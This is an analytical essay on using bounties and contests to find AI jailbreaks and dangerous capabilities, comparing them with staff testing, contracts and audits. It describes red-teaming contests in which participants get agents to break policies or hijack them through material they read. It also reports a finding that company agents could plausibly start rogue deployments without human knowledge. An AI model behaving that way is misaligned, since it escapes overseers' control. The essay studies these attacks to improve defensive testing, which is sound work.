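The simplest compromise would be for a company to publish each quarter how many universal jailbreaks it had confirmed, which areas they concerned, how serious they were and how many it had fixed. None of this would reveal how to reproduce the jailbreaks. For a capability bounty, the evaluator could also report which threshold the model crossed.

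The company would also need to publish how many people searched and for how long. Suppose a jailbreak exists and each hunter independently has a 5% chance of finding it. The chance that nobody finds it is about 60% with ten hunters and less than 1% with 100. An announcement of "no successful jailbreaks" would therefore be much stronger evidence that none exists if 100 people had searched than if ten had.

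Even publishing a count of findings can help attackers. If a company announces that one biology jailbreak exists and that it hasn't fixed it, attackers know that a search could succeed. The company could leave that finding out of the count until it has a fix, as long as it set a deadline for including it regardless. Otherwise, the most serious findings could stay out of the figures indefinitely.

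An organiser could also delay publication, but a capability with no fix could be just as dangerous after the usual 90 days. The public might also learn about a model only after the developer had replaced it. OpenAI's biology programme began testing GPT-5.6 about ten weeks after it began testing GPT-5.5. The organiser could avoid some of these problems by announcing the result quickly and withholding only the method, for as long as it remained dangerous.

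A hunter or organiser could also give the full details to a government body. A bill that Anthropic is promoting would require professional evaluators to do something similar. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, an outside evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the US Commerce Department about a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the model's release. The bill is not law, and the reporting duty would apply to registered evaluators, not bounty hunters.

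Seventy-two hours is a short time to check a capability claim, since METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. Early reports would have to be provisional, and the government would need to treat them that way. A single finding can have serious consequences. The US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after learning of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

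A government may also keep what it is told from the public. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating frontier models' cyber risks but doesn't plan to release the details. The column argues that a government would want to keep information about offensive and defensive capabilities private. Critics object that people can't trust a safety test they know nothing about. A bounty that reports to a government could partly answer this objection by publishing its own counts.

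### When one flaw affects several companies

Confidentiality causes another problem when a flaw affects more than one company. Many applications run on another company's model, so a jailbreak found in the application may be a weakness in the underlying model. As Piao and colleagues point out, the finder may not know whom to tell, especially if the application's maker doesn't disclose which model it uses. The same attack can also work on models that companies developed separately, probably because the companies use similar data and training methods.

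A hunter in OpenAI's biology programme might find a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model. The hunter's confidentiality agreement covers the method, so warning the rival could breach the agreement. OpenAI can protect its own product but has little commercial reason to help a competitor. If it protects only its own model, an attacker who discovers the method can still use it on the rival's. Even without the agreement, the hunter would have to find the right contact and fill in a different form at each company.

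*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed some form of public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The paper found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect them.

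The survey built on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the group's 2025 proposal for flaw reporting by outsiders. The group counts safety problems and other unwanted effects as flaws, as well as security weaknesses. HackerOne cites the paper among the recommendations behind its safe harbour for AI research.

FLARE-AI is the group's attempt at a common reporting form. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, and these answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, although a reporter can fill in up to 30. The system then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter can send it to several developers, government agencies and databases at once.

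FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, and people can download their own without sending them to anyone. This makes it a less attractive target for attackers than a central collection of unfixed flaws would be. It also leaves reporters to decide whom to warn. They may not know everyone a flaw affects, but the system suggests recipients based on their answers.

Child sexual abuse material needs different treatment because possessing or submitting the evidence can be illegal. Some child-safety specialists suggested that reporters send the evidence to the proper authorities and give FLARE-AI a separate report without it. A similar division could work for biology, with the dangerous answers going to a secure government body and a short description of the failure going to every developer it might affect.

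Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. In sessions resembling user tests, security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They found some terms ambiguous and asked for an "unknown" option for questions they couldn't answer, and the designers made changes in response. Several of the organisations that would receive reports have agreed to connect to the system.

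These sessions helped improve the form, but the researchers left it to future work to test whether the form leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster. A common form can't release anyone from an agreement they have already signed, so the hunter in OpenAI's programme would still need permission before using it to warn a rival.

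## Whether rewards widen coverage

Coverage is the share of a model's dangerous capabilities and failures that testing would reveal. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would take a complete list, including those nobody has found. An organiser can only look for signs that coverage has grown since the reward was introduced.

### What would count as wider coverage

One sign that rewards widen coverage is that hunters find new kinds of failure. Entrants in Twitter's bias contest found several, including the cropping algorithm's bias against people with white hair. Hunters can also find a familiar kind of failure where staff had missed it. For example, a developer may know that its agent sometimes reveals private data when handling emails, and learn from a hunter that it does the same with invoices.

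Showing that a model is more capable than the evaluator measured also counts, even if nothing has gone wrong with the model. In the hypothetical network bounty, the evaluator's best run ended at the fifth milestone, so a hunter who gets the model to the seventh has shown that the evaluator's estimate was too low.

To recognise any of these gains, the organiser needs to record what its staff already know before the first entry arrives. Staff who read a good entry may honestly believe they had already thought of it, and a company may prefer to say so. Some hunters would also have posted their findings online without a reward. The reward didn't cause those discoveries, but they are harder to identify.

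### Why totals are a poor measure

Organisers usually publish totals, which are easy to count. Some of the largest come from a contest that Gray Swan and AISI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the agents used in the contest, which were built on 22 models and had simulated tools and explicit policies. Participants tried to make the agents break those policies, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Almost 2,000 people competed for a prize pool of $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

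The contest's 62,000 successes did not each reveal a separate weakness. The organisers had chosen 44 target behaviours in advance, which gives 968 combinations of model and behaviour, so at most 968 successes could have been the first of their combination. The other 61,000 or so repeated an earlier outcome. Some of these may have used a new method, but others were close copies, since the paper found clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked on at least five behaviours.

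The prize rules encouraged this repetition. Some of the money depended on how many successes a participant had, and some rewarded speed or being the first to break a model. Paying for quantity makes sense if the aim is to collect attacks, and the organisers turned 4,700 of them into a test they can run on new models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which weren't in the contest. The collection is therefore useful even if the developers had seen everything in it before.

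The success rate was about 3.4% per attempt, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had had time to practise, which may have made it look weaker than it was.

All 22 models failed on every target behaviour, so the developers hadn't fixed these weaknesses before the contest, though they may have known about them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, and comparing the successful attempts with these companies' own test records from before March 2025 would show what the contest added. Because the organisers set the target behaviours, participants could discover new ways to cause a failure but had no reason to report a kind of failure that wasn't on the list.

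Gray Swan opened a larger contest on 20 October 2026, in which participants try to hijack an agent through material it reads while doing a task, such as a web page. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided the $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn reported on the contest at its launch, before there were any results.

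A count of hijackings from this contest will be hard to compare with the 2025 figures. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, skilled participants could usually get past even the best-protected models within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust. The attacks also demand more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. If the 2026 contest produces few successes, the safeguards may have improved, or the best attackers may have stayed away. Knowing how many people took part, and for how long, would help distinguish these explanations.

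The contest also can't measure what the models could do without their safeguards, because Gray Swan keeps them on in its public contests. It runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes with the safeguards off, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. The private contests are closer to a search for missed capabilities, but their results are less likely to become public.

Open contests reach people whom a company would be unlikely to hire as testers. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform, for example, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Finding such a person may be more useful to a developer than any single entry. However, the lawyer's performance doesn't show that they found anything the staff had missed.

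### The ChatGPT Feedback Contest

OpenAI's contest of late 2022 is a rare case where somebody compared the entries with the results of other testing. One researcher told Levermore, for his Rethink Priorities report, that the 1,500 entries had revealed no new failure modes and had produced fewer valuable examples than OpenAI's internal testing and independent audits.

The official rules of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) offered up to 20 participants $500 each, or $10,000 at most unless the company chose to substitute something more valuable. This supports Levermore's figure of $10,000 over the $20,000 in credits that Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) report in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*.

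Seger and colleagues also write that the entries revealed little that OpenAI's internal testers had not already noticed. This may not be independent confirmation, because Levermore co-wrote the paper and the judgement could come from the same interview.

The rules gave entrants little reason to look for the unexpected. Three OpenAI employees judged entries on three equally weighted criteria. One concerned harms that could arise in ordinary use, without anybody trying to provoke them. Another rewarded novelty, but an entry could also meet it by improving OpenAI's understanding of the system. The third rewarded ideas for collecting feedback from more people, which have nothing to do with finding failures. Entrants could submit as often as they liked but win only one prize, so somebody with a strong entry gained little by looking further.

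The judges also had little time for each entry. According to Levermore, staff spent roughly two working days on the criteria and a few more on judging. Even five full days of judging would allow only 1.6 minutes per entry on average. A judge could recognise a familiar problem in that time but could easily overlook a new one that needed some explanation.

The comparison with other testing is also uneven. OpenAI spent 10 to 100 times as long on outside testing and audits of GPT-4 as it did on the contest, so one would expect those to find more, though this comparison excludes the entrants' own time. The researcher's verdict is a reason to doubt that a cheap, broad contest will find new kinds of failure, but it is weak evidence about a well-funded search with a precise target.

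Levermore thought that public testing could be useful even when it revealed no new kinds of failure, because a developer can tell from the number of entries in each category which failures people run into most easily. That helps the developer decide what to fix first. But the contest's criteria and publicity also affected what people sent, so an overlooked category could be rare in the entries but common in actual use.

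### Outside work that raised measured capability

There is better evidence that outsiders can get higher scores from a model than its evaluators expect. AISI compared agents with a basic scaffold to agents with the best scaffold outside developers had built, using SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks. In late 2024, when the gap was widest, the outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, the newest model with a basic scaffold didn't match the previous generation's best agent, so an evaluator who used only basic scaffolds would have been at least a generation behind outsiders.

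The gap has narrowed since then. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important, whether the best agents were already solving nearly all the tasks, or whether outside developers hadn't yet adapted to the latest models.

These scaffolds show what outside effort can add, but not that a bounty would produce that effort. Developers build software agents to sell them, publish papers or climb a public leaderboard. Few people have similar reasons to build the best possible scaffold for planning a biological attack, so a prize might matter more there. Palisade's hacking competitions are more relevant evidence because they offered money, but the outside team that clearly beat Palisade's own agents relied mostly on work it had other reasons to do.

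### Whether outsiders find different software flaws

Software companies have kept records on bounties for much longer. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox web browsers. Chrome's programme paid 501 bounties and Firefox's paid 190. Reports from these programmes accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

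A quarter of the flaws is a substantial contribution, but without a bounty, a company's own staff might have found many of them a month later. Network Computing also reports the study's comparison of bounty hunters with the most productive employee on each team. Chrome's top employee found 263 flaws, while 371 flaws earned bounties. Firefox's found 48, while 148 earned bounties. (These bounty counts are lower than the study's totals, so they presumably leave some payments out.) The comparison shows that a crowd can find more flaws than one excellent employee, but it doesn't show that the crowd finds different ones.

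Finifter and colleagues had only anecdotes about whether rewards widen coverage, which Levermore quotes. Google had paid 31 awards for Chrome flaws that it considered clever or novel. After a contestant broke into Chrome at a Google competition, the company reviewed a whole part of the software and found several more flaws. One surprising report can therefore lead to the discovery of other flaws if somebody follows it up.

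A decade later, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, using 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. They worked out who had sent each report, in some cases by reading the comments and looking up the reporter. Outsiders had filed 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

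Staff and outsiders reported significantly different mixtures of flaws, by severity, technical cause and the part of the browser affected. In Chromium, for example, staff most often reported errors in which a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported errors in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Outsiders also concentrated more on the versions that the public uses, which accounted for 79% of their Chromium reports and 50% of those from staff.

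Atefi and colleagues conclude that bounties complement a company's own security team. That seems right, but with 25,000 reports their statistical test can detect very small differences, and the groups overlapped a good deal, with the same component of Chromium topping both lists. Some of the difference could also come from the division of labour, since staff have more reason than outsiders to test unfinished versions. A company might have got a similar result by telling half its staff to test the public version.

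Wider coverage is also most valuable where attackers are likely to look. Atefi and colleagues point out that a report is worth little if staff would have fixed the flaw before attackers found it, or if attackers would never have found it. They identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. The Firefox component that attackers exploited most often was relatively rare in outsiders' reports. With only 18 cases this could be chance, but it suggests that bounty hunters can search different places from staff and still miss the places attackers search.

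The browser studies suggest that outsiders will probably find a somewhat different mix of problems in AI models than staff do, even when both search hard. However, neither study involved dangerous capabilities. Browser bounty hunters can also examine the source code, whereas a hunter with an ordinary account sees only a model's output. Seger and colleagues considered it unclear how much this limited access would hinder outside testers.

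### Estimating the chance of something new

When hunters keep reporting the same failures, they may be running out of new ones to find. An organiser can use the Good-Turing rule to estimate the chance that the next valid report will describe a new kind of failure. The organiser sorts the valid reports by kind, counts the kinds that appear exactly once and divides that count by the total number of valid reports. If 60 of 200 valid reports are of kinds seen only once, the chance is roughly 30%.

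To see why, suppose one of the 200 reports, picked at random, had arrived last. It would have been new only if no other report was of the same kind. That is true of 60 of the 200.

The 30% is the probability that the next report reveals a new kind of failure, not an estimate of how many kinds are still missing. A few fairly common unreported kinds could produce that figure, and so could thousands of very rare ones. The rule also doesn't account for severity, so the most serious failure might still be unreported even when the chance of seeing a new kind is only 1%.

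The estimate depends heavily on how finely the judges sort the reports. If they treat every differently worded prompt as a separate kind, nearly all of the reports will be unique. If they group prompts that exploit the same weakness, perhaps only ten will be unique, and the estimate falls to 5%. The judges need to settle their categories before they start counting, because otherwise they could choose categories that produce almost any estimate they like.

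The rule also assumes that the next report will come from the same process as the earlier ones. Changing the prizes breaks this assumption. Suppose the 200 reports are mostly about hijacked agents and give an estimate of 5%. The organiser then doubles its prizes for biology, and 40% of the following reports are about biology. If half of those are of new kinds, and each of the other reports still has a 5% chance of being new, the true chance that the next report is of a new kind is 23%. The chance has risen because the hunters moved to an area that few people had searched, even though the model is the same.

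Paying only the first finder distorts the estimate even when the prizes stay the same. Hunters have no reason to report a failure they know somebody else has reported, so repeats disappear from the record. In the extreme case, every kind appears once and the rule gives 100%, though hunters may have found nearly everything. But if a method spreads online and dozens of people submit it, the repeats make the search look more complete than it is. Atefi and colleagues also found clusters in the browser data, where a second person was most likely to report a flaw within days of the first report, while other flaws stayed hidden for a long time.

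An organiser can reduce these problems by making a separate estimate for each area and each period between rule changes. It can also count each hunter only once per kind of discovery, so that splitting a discovery into ten reports has no effect. A small payment for independent duplicates would keep them in the record. Even with these precautions, the estimate gives only the chance that the next report will be new. An attacker with different skills and aims could have a much better chance of finding something that no hunter has tried.

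### What an unclaimed prize proves

An evals-based bounty may produce no valid reports. Levermore expected nobody to win a top prize, so an organiser needs to know what to conclude if nobody does.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain dangerous capability, and that hunters would find the capability half the time if the model had it. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability, and hunters would win the prize for 100 of them. Of the 900 models with unclaimed prizes, 100 would have the capability, so an unclaimed prize lowers the chance from 20% to about 11%.

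If hunters would find the capability only 5% of the time, they win the prize for ten models. Of the remaining 990, 190 have the capability, so the chance that a model has it is still 19%. In general, if *p* is the initial probability that a model has the capability and *d* is the chance that hunters would have found it and claimed the prize if it existed, the probability after the prize goes unclaimed is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

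| Chance that an existing capability would lead to a successful claim | Probability that the model has it, after no claim |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

The calculation assumes that the judge never pays for a false claim. Its result depends heavily on *d*, which the organiser usually doesn't know. For a claim to succeed, the hunter has to find the capability and report it, and the judge has to accept the report. In the earlier example of a judge who makes five checks, a sound claim had a 77% chance of passing them all. A search with a 65% chance of finding the capability would then have only a 50% chance of producing a successful claim. That chance falls further if the hunter decides to wait for a bigger prize.

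The difficulty of the search matters just as much. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort it needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. Suppose one weakness takes experts 10 hours to find on average and another takes 400, and the chance of finding each one stays constant from hour to hour. A 100-hour search would almost certainly find the first but would have only a 22% chance of finding the second.

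OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology prize seems to have gone unclaimed from April to July 2026. The company doesn't appear to have published how many people tried or for how long, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards were hard to break or little effort went into testing them.

A second unclaimed prize usually provides less evidence than the first that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose the organiser thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the capability and a 50% chance that the hunters have the right skills. Hunters with those skills would find an existing capability 90% of the time, and hunters without them 5% of the time. After one round without a claim, the probability that the model has the capability falls to about 12%. If the same hunters fail again, it falls only to about 10%, because their failure also suggests that they lack the skills. If a second group with unrelated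 skills failed instead, it could fall to about 6%.

An organiser can test its hunters by including capabilities that it has already demonstrated with difficulty. If it kept ten of these secret and hunters found four, that would suggest a *d* of around 40%. The real value for an undiscovered capability is probably lower, since somebody had already found the ten. If hunters found none of them, an unclaimed prize would be only weak evidence that the model lacks a capability.

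### Paying for searches that fail

Failed searches are therefore worth recording, but ordinary bounties don't collect them. A hunter who spends 80 hours on a model and finds nothing has learned which prompts and scaffolds don't work, but has no reason to write this down. Organisers who want evidence about coverage have to collect these records and will probably have to pay for them.

A useful record would include the exact model version, the number of runs, the tokens and hours used, the methods tried, the best partial result and the reason for stopping. The organiser can log most of this automatically if hunters work on a network it hosts. Hunters would then only need to explain the ideas behind their attempts, which logs cannot capture.

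Hourly pay would encourage hunters to leave an agent running without searching seriously. A fixed fee for an adequate record of the search is safer, provided the hunter has also shown some competence. In the network bounty, the organiser could offer $1,500 to a hunter who matches the evaluator's best result by reaching the fifth milestone, then makes a serious attempt to go further and fails. The fifth milestone is required because failure by someone who can't get that far wouldn't show that the seventh is difficult. The organiser would pay for the computing, and would approve a short plan beforehand to avoid paying 40 people to try the same thing.

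Such a fee could also change what people look for. In the earlier invented example, a hunter could expect $315 from an 80-hour search for a rare, severe flaw, or about $4 an hour, because the search had a 98% chance of finding nothing. A $1,500 fee for a documented failure would raise this to about $22 an hour, slightly more than the $20 an hour for seeking a common flaw. Forty failed searches would cost $60,000 in fees. The fee is small next to the $20,000 prize for reaching the seventh milestone, so a hunter who succeeded would have little reason to report a failure instead.

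This differs from a grant because the hunter is paid only for delivering a usable record. People will still try to cheat, perhaps by inventing explanations or making half-hearted runs with an AI tool. METR's experience with testers who timed themselves shows how hard it is to check unobserved work. The organiser could limit each person to one or two fees, rerun a random sample and refuse to pay hunters whose logs show they didn't follow their plans. If it can't afford to pay everyone whose record qualifies, it could pay a random selection of them.

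Skilled hunters may also be reluctant to hand over methods that failed on one model but could win a prize on the next. An organiser could promise to keep the methods private for six months and publish only the totals. It should publish the totals even when somebody wins, because ten successes from 100 hours of work are very different evidence from ten successes from 10,000 hours.

### A trial that could settle the question

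No contest so far has compared bounty hunters with the alternatives under equal conditions. A fair trial would give the evaluator's own staff, hired contractors and bounty hunters the same model and equal budgets. It would also need a second team of staff for comparison, because two groups rarely find exactly the same things, and anything new the hunters found might be due simply to adding another group.

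The invented results below show why this matters. Judges have sorted each team's findings into kinds of failure.

| Team | Kinds of failure found | Kinds that the first staff team missed |
|---|---|---|
| First staff team | 20 | – |
| Second staff team | 20 | 8 |
| Contractors | 22 | 9 |
| Bounty hunters | 24 | 14 |

The hunters found 14 kinds that the first staff team had missed. A second staff team would have added eight for the same money, so the advantage of using hunters is six kinds. The contractors' advantage of one kind could easily be luck.

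Every team would test the same fixed version of the model, over the same period and on the same isolated network. If only the staff could use a version that never refuses, the trial would measure the value of access instead of the value of a bounty. Bounty hunters usually don't get such a version, so to give them one, the organiser would have to vet them or use harmless tasks. The teams couldn't share findings until the trial ended.

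For the costs to be equal, the hunters' budget has to cover publicity, hosting and the checking of false claims as well as prizes, and the staff's budget has to include overheads as well as salaries. Unclaimed prize money would leave the hunters' side cheaper, so the organiser could spend it on fees for documented failed searches. The organiser should also record unpaid hours. If 200 hunters work for nothing and three win prizes, the bounty may seem cheap to the organiser while using far more skilled labour than the other teams did.

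Judges shouldn't know which team produced a finding. Claims would need to be rerun, and reports would need to be stripped of names and put into a common format, since polish could reveal that a report came from staff. Judges would count new kinds of failure separately from improvements in measured capability, because a team could do well on the first and badly on the second. To measure how thoroughly each team had searched, the organiser would verify a few abilities beforehand, keep them secret and check how many each team found.

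Testing one model wouldn't be enough, because a single brilliant hunter could decide the result. In the browser study by Finifter and colleagues, most people who earned anything had earned only one reward, so a second contest might attract different talent. A pilot with four teams, four models and $50,000 per team for each model would cost $800,000. That is more than the $500,000 Levermore expected to pay out in prizes, and the pilot might still be too small to detect a modest difference. Using older open-weight models and harmless tasks would reduce the risks, but the results might not apply to the newest systems.

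The organiser could then spend a year recording any new capabilities that other people find in the model. Seger and colleagues note that people sometimes continue to elicit new capabilities from a model many months after its release. These discoveries would give an independent, partial list of what all four teams might have found. If the hunters had already reported 12 of 20 later discoveries and the second staff team only five, that would be much stronger evidence for a bounty than the number of entries it attracted.

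## Who pays, and how bounties compare with contracts and audits

Whoever pays for a bounty usually sets the targets, chooses the judges and decides what to publish, and may prefer some results to others. This would be a concern even if a fair trial showed that bounty hunters found more than hired evaluators.

### Three possible sponsors

A developer can give bounty hunters an unreleased model, pay for their computing and act on what they find. Anthropic used its first two bounty rounds to test safeguards before customers relied on them. But a developer that pays for a missed capability also admits that its own testing fell short, perhaps in the week of a launch. It can avoid that embarrassment without rejecting a valid claim by choosing what the bounty covers. For example, a company worried about its model's hacking ability can run a bounty on biology instead.

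An independent evaluator has no product to sell, and it can set thresholds that a developer would rather avoid. But it needs outside funding, and it needs the developer's permission to test anything beyond the public product. Its reputation is also at stake, because every prize for a capability it missed corrects its own published result. If it also runs the bounty, as Levermore proposed, a different organisation should probably hear appeals.

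A government can keep a dangerous finding in a secure facility, and it may have the power to restrict the model. But its agencies have different goals. One that protects hospital networks would want the developer to block a newly discovered hacking ability, while one that breaks into foreign networks might want to use it. A government may also lack staff who can judge the claims submitted for a bounty.

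A government could fund the prizes, while an independent evaluator judges the claims and the developer supplies the model. The developer could still block the bounty by withdrawing the model, unless it had promised in advance not to.

### METR's unpaid assessments

A developer can keep this kind of influence even when it pays the evaluator nothing. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier AI systems, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access and free tokens. METR is funded by donations, plus a small contract to advise the European AI Office. It can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

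Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, listed some of its conflicting incentives in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. One was that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR has since tightened its rules on donations. Another was free access to models, which METR still accepts.

The model access that developers give METR can be worth a lot. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, ten runs of 100 million tokens each would cost $10,000, and an evaluator may want hundreds of runs. METR refuses fees, which keeps its income separate from its findings, but a developer that disliked a report could still stop supplying tokens or unreleased models.

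METR's published work reflects this dependence. It lists 22 risk assessments and marks 19 of them as partnerships with companies. The other three, which it produced without any company's involvement, all covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR could test other companies' models as an ordinary customer, but it wouldn't see their internal versions or raw reasoning.

METR describes the compromises in detail in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and explained how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

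The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier agreements. But any of them could have left the pilot silently before approving the release of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also redact private information, and METR pointed out a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

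METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer disclosure rules for future assessments.

An unannounced withdrawal would do more damage to a bounty, because a developer could wait until somebody crossed a threshold and then withdraw its model before the organiser announced the result. The organiser should therefore name the participating models at the start and get each developer to commit to the full testing period.

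Evaluators can learn more by working inside a company. METR embedded at Anthropic for a red-teaming exercise, a simulated attack meant to expose weaknesses, and drew on that exercise for its report. An Anthropic employee had initiated the collaboration. An embedded evaluator can examine how a company monitors its own agents, which a bounty hunter with an ordinary account can't. But the evaluator also depends more on the company's goodwill, unless a contract guarantees its access and right to publish.

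Money may now be a smaller obstacle for independent evaluators. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. The prize money Levermore expected to pay out would be less than 1% of that. Barnes described hiring as METR's central constraint, partly because AI companies pay well. Judging bounty claims requires the same scarce people, so an organiser might find it easier to fund the prizes than to hire judges.

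### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists have tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they check. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits. Plants hired and paid private firms to do them. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the required measurements.

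The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half stayed under the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900 at the time) from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.

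In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that roughly 85% of readings were within the legal limit. Back-checks put the true figure at 56%, so about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

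The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to around 5% of readings. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest auditors. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) at plants under the new system, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

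The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could undermine the higher fee by paying the auditor on the side. If plants could still choose their auditors, back-checks would be less effective because a reputation for leniency would bring in business.

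More frequent inspections seem to have achieved less. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same researchers give preliminary results from a parallel trial that doubled government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought this was because any punishment was still several steps away.

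Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, after waiting for a court's approval. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the regulator still hadn't introduced on-site back-checks. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but changed nothing. Without back-checks, Gujarat's version may work less well than the one the researchers tested.

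### What could carry over to AI

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge large developers a levy and pay evaluators a fixed fee that covers proper elicitation. It could also use the pool to buy tokens at the normal price, so that developers couldn't punish an evaluator by cutting off free tokens. Evaluators would still need a separate guarantee of access to unreleased models.

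Random assignment is harder to apply to AI. In the experiment's first year, Gujarat had 42 private audit firms that took much the same measurements, whereas an AI evaluator that can judge a network attack may know nothing about viruses, and few organisations can test either well. But much of the benefit may come from preventing plants from choosing or dismissing their auditor. A regulator could place the same limit on AI developers by assigning evaluators according to their expertise.

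Back-checks would be easier in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, whereas pollution can change between an audit and a back-check. A second team could repeat a fifth of the evaluations, including those in which the model failed, and would catch many invented results and scoring errors.

Back-checks would be less useful for finding missed capabilities, because both teams might use the same weak scaffold and agree on a score that is too low. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants in the same way, but no instrument can measure the most a model can do.

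Paying for agreement could backfire. If a skilled evaluator gets a model to the seventh milestone of a network attack and a weaker back-checker gets it only to the fifth, a formula like Gujarat's would count the better result as an error. The organiser should instead rerun the higher result and reward it if it is reproduced. An evals-based bounty works much like this. Anyone can be the back-checker, but only a verified result above the evaluator's own earns the prize.

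The lower pollution in Gujarat also depended on a regulator that could punish plants. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their utilities disconnected at least once. An honest report on an AI model will change less if nobody has the power to act on it. The 29% rate of false readings also doesn't measure how often AI evaluators distort their results, which would require back-checks of their work.

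### How bounties compare with other ways to pay

Bounty hunters earn money only for certain results, while staff, contractors and auditors usually earn it for doing the work. The table compares typical versions of each arrangement. An organiser could also combine them, for instance by paying a contractor a bonus for an important discovery.

| | Bounty | Salaried evaluators | Contract | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
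| What triggers payment | An accepted finding | Continued employment | Delivery of the agreed work | Completion of the required checks |
| Access to the model | Usually the public version, sometimes more for vetted hunters | Often internal versions and records | Whatever the contract grants | Whatever the law or audit agreement grants |
| Tests that find nothing | Usually unpaid and unrecorded | Paid, but the employer may keep them private | Paid, and usually in the client's report | Paid, and in the audit report if the rules require it |
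| Variety of testers | Potentially wide, but hunters choose themselves | Limited to the people the employer hires | Limited to the firms the client chooses | Limited to qualified auditors |
| Responsibility for completeness | The organiser, because no hunter has to test anything | The employer | The contractor, within the agreed scope | The auditor, for the required checks |

The last row explains why a bounty can't guarantee that a required test takes place. Suppose a law requires ten tests before a company releases a model, and an organiser offers a prize for each. Fifty hunters sign up, and each independently chooses one test. If they choose among the ten with equal probability, the chance that nobody picks a particular test is about 0.5%. But if each hunter has a 1% chance of choosing a slow and unfamiliar biology test, the chance that nobody runs it is about 60%.

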